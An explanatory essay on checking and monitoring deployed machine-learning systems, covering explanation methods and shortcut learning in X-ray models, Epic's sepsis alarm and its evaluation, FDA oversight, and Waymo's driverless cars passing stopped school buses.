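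In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated that position by deliberately building faulty models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a model estimating bone age could use it as a shortcut. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other categories. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the category that had carried the signal in training, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

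They then tried three types of post hoc explanation. *Feature attribution* highlights the pixels that mattered most, as saliency maps do. *Concept activation* measures how much the output depends on something the user names, such as stripes. *Training-point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced an output.

When the researchers knew the signal and examined images that contained it, the first two methods could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The explanations did not conclusively distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones when the researchers examined only ordinary images. A saliency map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the X-ray, just as the ordinary texts gave no sign of the planted trigger. Feature attribution also produced false alarms, in which a normal model appeared to rely on the signal.

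Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the fault. In the warned group, only concept activation helped, and only when the signal was visible.

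Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with dogs, because they would at least know that a metal token in the corner has nothing to do with pneumonia. But they would still have to examine enough explanations. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only "once you look at many images".

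*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a more optimistic reply to Adebayo and colleagues. It instead measures how well one could tell a faulty model from a normal one given only their explanations. By this measure, explanations often contained a good deal of information about the shortcut, but frequently in a form that people could not see. Software might therefore be able to detect faulty models from explanations that look normal to a doctor, but someone would first have to build and test it.

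Other critics doubt that post hoc explanations belong in hospitals at all. In a 2021 article in *Science*, Boris Babic and colleagues warned, much as Durán and Jongsma did, that doctors may wrongly feel they understand a model after reading such an explanation. Babic and colleagues thought regulators should focus less on explainability and more on how well a device works when people use it, including through clinical trials of at least some riskier devices.

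*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning, though it says explanations can be vital. It warns especially about explanations that match what a doctor already believes but not what the model is doing, since the doctor may then follow bad advice. A saliency map that highlights the lungs could easily have this effect. It shows which part of the image the model responded to, but not whether the model responded to signs of disease or to the sharpness of the picture.

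Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that explanation methods can all agree and still be wrong, so comparing them is an imperfect safeguard. There is usually no known correct explanation to check them against. They propose first checking that each method gives consistent results in similar cases, and only then asking whether different methods agree. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, add that a faithful explanation can be inconsistent, because it will change abruptly if the model reacts abruptly to small changes in an image.

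These doubts concern post hoc methods. Research on the internals of models, which has concentrated on language models, may eventually give more dependable results.

### Testing at more hospitals

A much simpler approach is to test the model at other hospitals. In 2020, this kind of test quickly exposed a failure. Gichoya (2020), in *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, ran COVID-Net on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from before the pandemic, and the model classified 55.3% of them as COVID-19. That result was enough to show that the model was unfit for use, without any explanation of its predictions.

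A single external test can also miss a model's weaknesses. A second model, CoroNet, gave false alarms on only 1.3% of the same collection. But *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that CoroNet, COVID-Net and a third model all did far worse on outside data than on the public benchmark, where each had an AUC above 0.93. Clinicians reviewed 500 saliency maps for the benchmark images and found that the models often focused on bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy patches typical of COVID-19. In this case, the saliency maps showed signs of a problem even on images from the internal test.

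With better data, scores can hold up at new hospitals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82 on four datasets with different patients and equipment. The model was consistent but not very good, and at a fixed threshold it found only about half of the COVID-19 cases. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (2021) describes a tool that researchers ran live across 12 American hospitals, much as London recommends for medical models generally. Its AUC was about 0.70 and stayed fairly steady during the pilot. These scores are far below those on the public benchmark, but they are a more realistic guide to what a hospital could expect.

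External tests can also miss shortcuts, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that, at both new and familiar hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the technician had taken the X-ray. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both, a model could score better at both by recognising men.

Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH images of collapsed lungs show one. A model may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Suppose that 80% of the test patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, and that the model finds 95% of those cases but only 50% of the others. Its overall detection rate is

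0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86%.

Other hospitals use the same treatment, so the rate would probably be similar there. But in an emergency department, where doctors need the model to find untreated patients, it would miss half of them. Testing the model separately on patients without tubes would expose the problem. A radiologist might think of this test from experience, or someone might think of it after seeing a saliency map that highlighted the tube.

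A hospital deciding whether to buy a model can reject it if it fails an external test. But a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know why it failed, because retraining it on more images with the same shortcut would do little good.

Even then, the developer may be able to learn enough by studying the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of them can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut that a diagnostic model might learn. These networks found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, the benchmark on which COVID-Net and CoroNet had scored well, but they found neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. The method does not require an explanation of any diagnostic model,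 but it finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to build a detector for.

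## A hospital sepsis alarm after it went into use

A hospital can test an X-ray model on its own images before buying it. But hundreds of American hospitals started using a sepsis alarm from the company that makes their record-keeping software, and about three years passed before outside researchers published a large test of it.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis or something milder. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis alarm in 2018. Several times an hour, the alarm's model used each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff received an alert when the score reached a level the hospital had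 chosen.

### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic's internal documents gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published results from 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. Counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert level that Michigan used, the alarm:

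- missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%)
- went off during 6,971 stays (18%)
- was right about 12% of the patients it flagged, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

The last figure is based on staff responding only to a patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reported that if staff had checked again every time the score was high, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

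Tech Brew (2021) described the model as correct 63% of the time instead of 76%. This misreads the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. An alarm that never went off would have been correct for 93% of these stays.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions, saying that Michigan had set a low alert level, which produces more false alarms. But the level was within the range that Epic recommended. Epic also cited a hospital group in South Carolina where its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Better evidence for the alarm came from a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. When doctors and pharmacists could see the warnings, flagged patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. So an alarm with a poor AUC can still help in the right setting.

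These findings support people who trust testing over explanation. The Michigan researchers found the weakness by comparing alerts with what happened to patients, and the Cleveland trial measured a benefit without anyone having to know how the model worked.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic had reported better results than Michigan found, partly because of how it had labelled its training data. The Michigan results alone did not show this cause. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it could not learn from cases they missed.

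The alarm's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. The alarm would then be predicting what the doctor already suspected.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They calculated the model's performance on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

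| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. However, the model also had less information early in a stay, so not all of the fall is due to its reliance on clinicians. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Lack of information could therefore account for more than half of the decline.

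Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had found benefits from the same model in different workflows.

Diagnosing this fault mostly required transparency. A list of inputs and a description of the labels were enough to raise the suspicion, and a test designed around that suspicion confirmed it. The first version was a logistic regression, which is simple enough to read, but it was opaque to outsiders because it was proprietary. Published weights would have provided a general explanation, showing directly how much an antibiotic order added to the score.

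Knowing the cause also helps predict where else the alarm will perform poorly, namely wherever doctors usually act before it does. But it doesn't predict every case. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a comparison of nine hospitals which found that the model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A hospital with a large cancer ward would probably have learned this only by measuring the model's performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the model's first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

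### More alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the alarm because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it:

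| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

The count cannot establish that the model failed under distribution shift, although it looks that way. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and a good alarm would also have gone off for a larger share of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected to monitor a system may not support claims about how well it performs.

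Nurses could see that the alerts had become unmanageable without knowing the cause, and switching the alarm off was reasonable. But the cause matters for deciding when to switch it back on. If alerts had increased because patients were sicker, their number would fall once routine operations resumed. If the virus had changed what a high score meant, hospitals might have to retrain the model. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) notes that the shutdown was temporary.

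### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that the company now advised training the model on each hospital's own data and had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The new version uses boosted trees, so Epic replaced a readable kind of model with an opaque one.

Epic's updated sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. This doesn't show that boosted trees caused the improvement, because Epic also changed the labels and the training data.

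The new version also did well on the test that the old one had failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Researchers knew to run this test because they understood what was wrong with the first version.

False alarms remain a problem. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot just copy another's setting. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if a routine blood count isn't back yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before they had a usable score, and the researchers excluded them.

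Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. These figures make the model look better than it is, because 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom were easy to recognise as low risk. Under the definition that Epic had used for training, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

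Neither study measured whether the new alarm saves lives. Hospitals that train the model on their own data also end up with slightly different models, so the alarm's record at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well it will work at another.

In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one. Others had turned the alarm off or stopped paying attention to it, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, and start-ups are now testing rival models.

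### How hospitals can monitor a model

The most direct check compares a model's outputs with what later happened to the patients. Dutta and colleagues did this every week for almost six months and found no decline. The check takes time because patients can't be counted until they develop sepsis or go home. By the usual statistical standard, a hospital also needs about 190 sepsis patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of cases its alarm catches. Michigan Medicine, with about eight cases a day, would reach that number in less than a month, while a small hospital with one case a week would need more than three and a half years.

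A successful alarm also distorts the data used to judge it. If it flags 100 patients who are all about to develop sepsis, and prompt treatment prevents 30 of the cases, the records will show 30 false alarms. I.M. Matters describes a simulation in which using models in intensive care made those models, and others at the same hospital, less accurate. An alarm can also seem more accurate than it is. Common definitions of sepsis count a blood culture and antibiotics as evidence of infection, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both may help the patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues considered this risk in 2026, but found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after hospitals adopted the new version.

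Hospitals don't have to wait for outcomes to see whether a model's inputs or scores have changed. A common measure is the *population stability index*, which sorts patients into groups and compares each group's old and new share:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Dividing the pandemic patients into those with and without an alert gives

(0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205 ÷ 0.094) + (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795 ÷ 0.906) ≈ 0.10.

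As a rule of thumb, analysts ignore values below 0.1 and treat those above 0.25 as a major change. By this rule, a shift that made nurses ask for relief would have drawn little attention. The index is also sometimes high for an input that hardly affects the model's output.

A third method uses explanations. It tracks how much each input contributes to the scores, which for a logistic regression is easy to calculate:

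contribution = weight × (patient's value − average value).

If, for example, an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.2 and the share of patients with one rises from its usual 25% to 60%, antibiotics add 1.2 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.42 to the average score before it is converted to a probability. This raises the predicted odds of sepsis by about half. A hospital that saw this would know why alerts had increased. For complex models, analysts estimate each input's contribution with post hoc methods such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs.

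This method can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to sepsis. If nobody changes the model, the contributions can change only when the inputs do. If a new germ causes sepsis without fever, for instance, the model can get worse while the inputs and contributions stay the same. The hospital can detect this only by checking outcomes.

*AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, is useful for comparing the three methods. The researchers could not get Epic's model, so they built imitations from its published list of inputs, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. In October 2015, the hospital switched to a new diagnosis coding system, whose codes were not in the training data.

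| Model | AUC, 2008–2010 | AUC, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.633 |

Outcome checks would have revealed the neural network's collapse, but not its cause. A check on inputs could have detected the new codes almost immediately, but not whether they mattered. Tracking each input's contribution to the predictions would have helped with that by showing how much the model relied on the codes. The new codes were a major cause of the decline, as Yang and colleagues say, but only for the neural network. The logistic regression, which is closer to Epic's first version, declined just as much without the codes. Yang and colleagues also found that doctors were taking fewer samples early in a patient's stay, which delayed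 the recorded onset of sepsis.

Testing on a random mix of patients from all years would have hidden the problem. In that test, the neural network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them, so the codes created a risk while adding almost no accuracy.

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, reports figures on monitoring explanations in another field, bank-fraud detection. The model was 98.46% accurate, and its performance reports showed no problems. But when auditors arrived, 23% of its decisions fell below the required standard of explanation, which depended partly on whether two post hoc methods agreed. This shows that accuracy checks will not reveal whether a company can still explain its decisions. Because accuracy stayed high, the case doesn't show that worsening explanations give early warning of errors. The 23% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the share of poorly explained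 decisions grew by 0.8 percentage points a week, which would have added about 40 points over the year.

### What the US regulator requires

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease. Before selling most such devices, a company must show that they are safe and effective or, in many cases, substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that companies describe an AI model and its training data, report its performance for different groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor it.

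Companies normally need a new review for a significant update. They can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA approves along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks and benefits. It can cover retraining a model at individual hospitals, which Epic now recommends.

Once a device is in use, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them. But a missed case of sepsis is easy to attribute to the illness, as heart attacks were among people taking rofecoxib. The FDA can order further studies of some devices, but it has no general rule requiring hospitals or manufacturers to keep measuring a model's accuracy. In September 2025, it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

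The FDA puts more weight on transparency than on explanations. In principles published in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators ask companies to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance, but its logic only "when available", so the FDA can approve an opaque model.

Explanations matter more for software whose developers want to avoid FDA review altogether. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 the FDA listed software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm as an example of software that does not qualify for this exemption. The agency relaxed parts of its guidance in January 2026, but an urgent alarm like Epic's would probably still count as a device because clinicians have little time to check the basis for it.

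Hospitals adopted Epic's alarm without FDA review. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* adds that no formal system monitored its safety or performance across hospitals. At least one other sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, has FDA authorisation, granted in April 2024.

### A proposal to monitor explanations in the NHS

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes that British hospitals keep checking explanations for as long as a model is in use. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the proposal is not National Health Service (NHS) policy. Existing NHS standards require software suppliers and hospitals to keep a log of hazards, argue that the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitor the software after release. But these standards were written for predictable software and don't specify what evidence an AI model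 needs.

Gigiu would add explanations at five points. General explanations would help to identify hazards, and explanations of individual predictions would help to verify the model during development. Clinicians would then judge whether they could use the explanations, and the supplier would summarise the findings in its safety case before release. After release, the hospital would track whether the explanations still matched the clinical reasoning that people had approved, and would review or retrain the model if they did not.

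Gigiu illustrates the idea with a simulated sepsis alarm, so there is no evidence yet that it would protect patients. The approach relies largely on post hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME, whose explanations may not match what the model did. Tracking explanations after release might not have exposed the fault in Epic's first version, because the model relied on antibiotic orders from the start. The earlier checks would have had a better chance of exposing it if a clinician had seen antibiotics on the list of important inputs and asked who had ordered them and why.

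## Driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has a much longer track record than Epic's sepsis alarm. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers. But in the autumn of 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and they kept doing so after Waymo changed the software to prevent it.

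### Waymo's crash record

Waymo calculates and publishes the comparison with human drivers itself. It counts its own crashes using reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, which it adjusts because its taxis spend more time in some districts than others. The comparison includes crashes no matter who was at fault.

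| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it lists the crash reports it used so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. The human figures are less certain than Waymo's own. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate in the first row to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. The human figures also leave out freeways, so they can't be used to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers there.

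The last row means that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing generously for chance, Waymo's true rate is unlikely to be above 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker because deaths are much rarer.

### What miles without a failure can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is

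(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*).

If *np* is 3, this chance is about 5%. So if testers have seen no failures in *n* trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For any level of confidence *C*, the number of failure-free trials needed to show that the rate is below *p* is

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this formula to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would need

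*n* = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, as opposed to just showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling rides.

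Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the 275 million required. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of none would be 5.2%. But the requirement assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. It seems unfair to blame the Waymo car for that, but if a company counts one such death, the distance it needs rises to 435 million miles.

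The formula also assumes that the miles resemble those the cars will drive in future, that the chance of a death is the same on every mile, and that the company records every failure. The last assumption matters a lot for failures that are less noticeable than a death. If a company learns of only half its failures, a clean record over *n* miles supports a limit of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the cars must drive twice as far to support the same limit.

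Waymo could collect 271 million miles only by carrying the public, so most of this evidence came after the decision to let the cars operate without drivers. The staged argument includes a period of supervised use, but of unspecified length. For rare failures, that period could be longer than any company would be willing to wait.

### New cities and new software

Combining miles from different cities can hide how little evidence there is about each one. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles around Atlanta by June 2026 without a crash that caused serious injury. By the rule of three, the true rate there could be as high as 3/8.6 = 0.35 per million miles, which is above the local human rate of 0.22. In Austin, with 21.1 million miles and no such crash, the limit is 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17. The cars' good record in Phoenix should count for something in Atlanta, but using it assumes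 that the two cities present similar dangers.

Software updates raise the same problem. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. One release was in wide use for roughly eight weeks that autumn, or about 16 million miles. If each release counts as a new system, even a record with no deaths would only show that the death rate was below 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. Treating each release as new is surely too strict, since most of the software stays the same. But counting all the miles driven on earlier releases assumes that the update did no harm, which is what testers are trying to find out.

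*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied to driverless cars in 2019, offers a way between these extremes. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, engineers need a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, before they see the road data. Few could defend such a detailed opinion. In the conservative version, they need only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". They then use the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

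Let θ be the engineers' initial confidence that the rate is at most some low value *q*, and let *p* be the higher rate that they want to rule out. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly *q* with probability θ, and otherwise lies just above *p*, where a fault is hardest to notice. After *n* miles without a failure, their confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* becomes

θe^(−*qn*) / (θe^(−*qn*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)).

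Setting this to 95% gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − *q*).

If *p* is the human death rate and *q* is a tenth of it, the distances are:

| Confidence before driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Weak prior evidence doesn't help, since a company that starts out 50% confident needs slightly more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. Strong evidence cuts the distance by nearly three-quarters. But a company that declared itself 95% confident would need no miles, so the result depends on what supports the initial figure. That support might come from simulations, tests on closed tracks, the record of the previous release, or an analysis of how the system works and what an update changed. Such an analysis is a general explanation, so understanding the design can replace some of the miles, but only if the explanation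 is right. Even the reduced distance of 76 million miles would have taken Waymo about nine months at its October 2025 pace, and Waymo replaced the release that caused the school bus problem in less than three months.

### The school buses in Austin and Atlanta

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers must stop and wait until it has finished, because children may cross the road in front of the bus.

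Waymo's cars are also supposed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted the movements of other road users in a new way, and by mid-September it had installed this widely. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule and the new software sometimes combined to make a car pass a school bus it had stopped or slowed down for. The software calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

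The rule about blocking was in place before the update and had not caused this behaviour. An engineer who checked either feature separately could easily have found nothing wrong.

Waymo says it found the first known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove past before the bus's arm had retracted. The same day, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car stopping beside a school bus, then driving around its front, close to children getting off, and away down its other side. The video reached the news, and on 17 October NHTSA opened an inquiry. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists this one media report as its evidence. But NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been other incidents, given how many miles the cars were driving and what Waymo had told the agency about this one.

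Waymo's driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses many times in Austin, where the buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email sent to Waymo on 24 November, cites 19 violations that the school district had documented. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped operating its taxis at the times when children get on and off buses, as the district had requested. According to The Robot Report, a student was still in the road during one of the violations.

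By then, Waymo's engineers had investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to stop cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

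### Violations after the repair

The Robot Report also says that five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet, since Waymo took almost two weeks to install it across the fleet. But the violations continued into 2026.

The best-documented case happened in Austin on 12 January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it in detail. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends improvements, but it cannot order a recall. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car's system sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the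 car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, including one that followed the Waymo car.

This fault was different from the one that Waymo had described in the recall. The car stopped correctly, but a human assistant gave the wrong answer. Better predictions by the software might not have prevented this. The record of the question and the reply was enough for investigators to find out what went wrong, without explaining a model. They still have to work out why the assistant answered "No", and why the system depended on a single answer.

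The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet announced a probable cause. It is also investigating a violation two days later, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board added another violation, from 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

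The repair may have worked better than this suggests. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year has passed since the repair. If the cars had passed 20 buses in the first two months and 30 in the following year, most of the violations would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by 75%. People were also watching Waymo's cars more closely by then. Still, the repair did not end the violations. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That would fit a later improvement, but schools were on summer holiday for part of that period, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

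### Failures per mile and failures per bus

Waymo's crash rates don't include these incidents because no collision occurred. Even if passing stopped school buses did lead to collisions, a crash rate per mile might not reveal the problem for many years.

Here is an invented example. Suppose Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week and meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, or 200 times a week. Suppose they illegally pass 5% of these buses, while human drivers pass 0.5%, and that one illegal passing in 10,000 seriously injures a child.

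| | Waymo's cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal passings per 200 buses | 10 | 1 |
| Illegal passings per million miles | 5 | 0.5 |
| Serious injuries per million miles | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

The cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses, but their total rate of serious-injury crashes would rise only from, say, 0.0100 to 0.0105 per million miles, still about a twentieth of the human rate. At this mileage, the fleet would injure one child in about 19 years. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of a model whose errors all fell on 1% of its cases, except that here nobody would count most of the errors as failures.

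Counting violations per stopped bus would make the problem obvious within a week and make a repair much easier to check. By the rule of three, 600 stopped buses in a row without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars now pass fewer than 0.5% of stopped buses. In the example, the cars would encounter that many in three weeks of ordinary driving. Waymo could also stage such encounters on a closed track before releasing an update, although these might not reproduce the traffic that triggered the fault in Austin.

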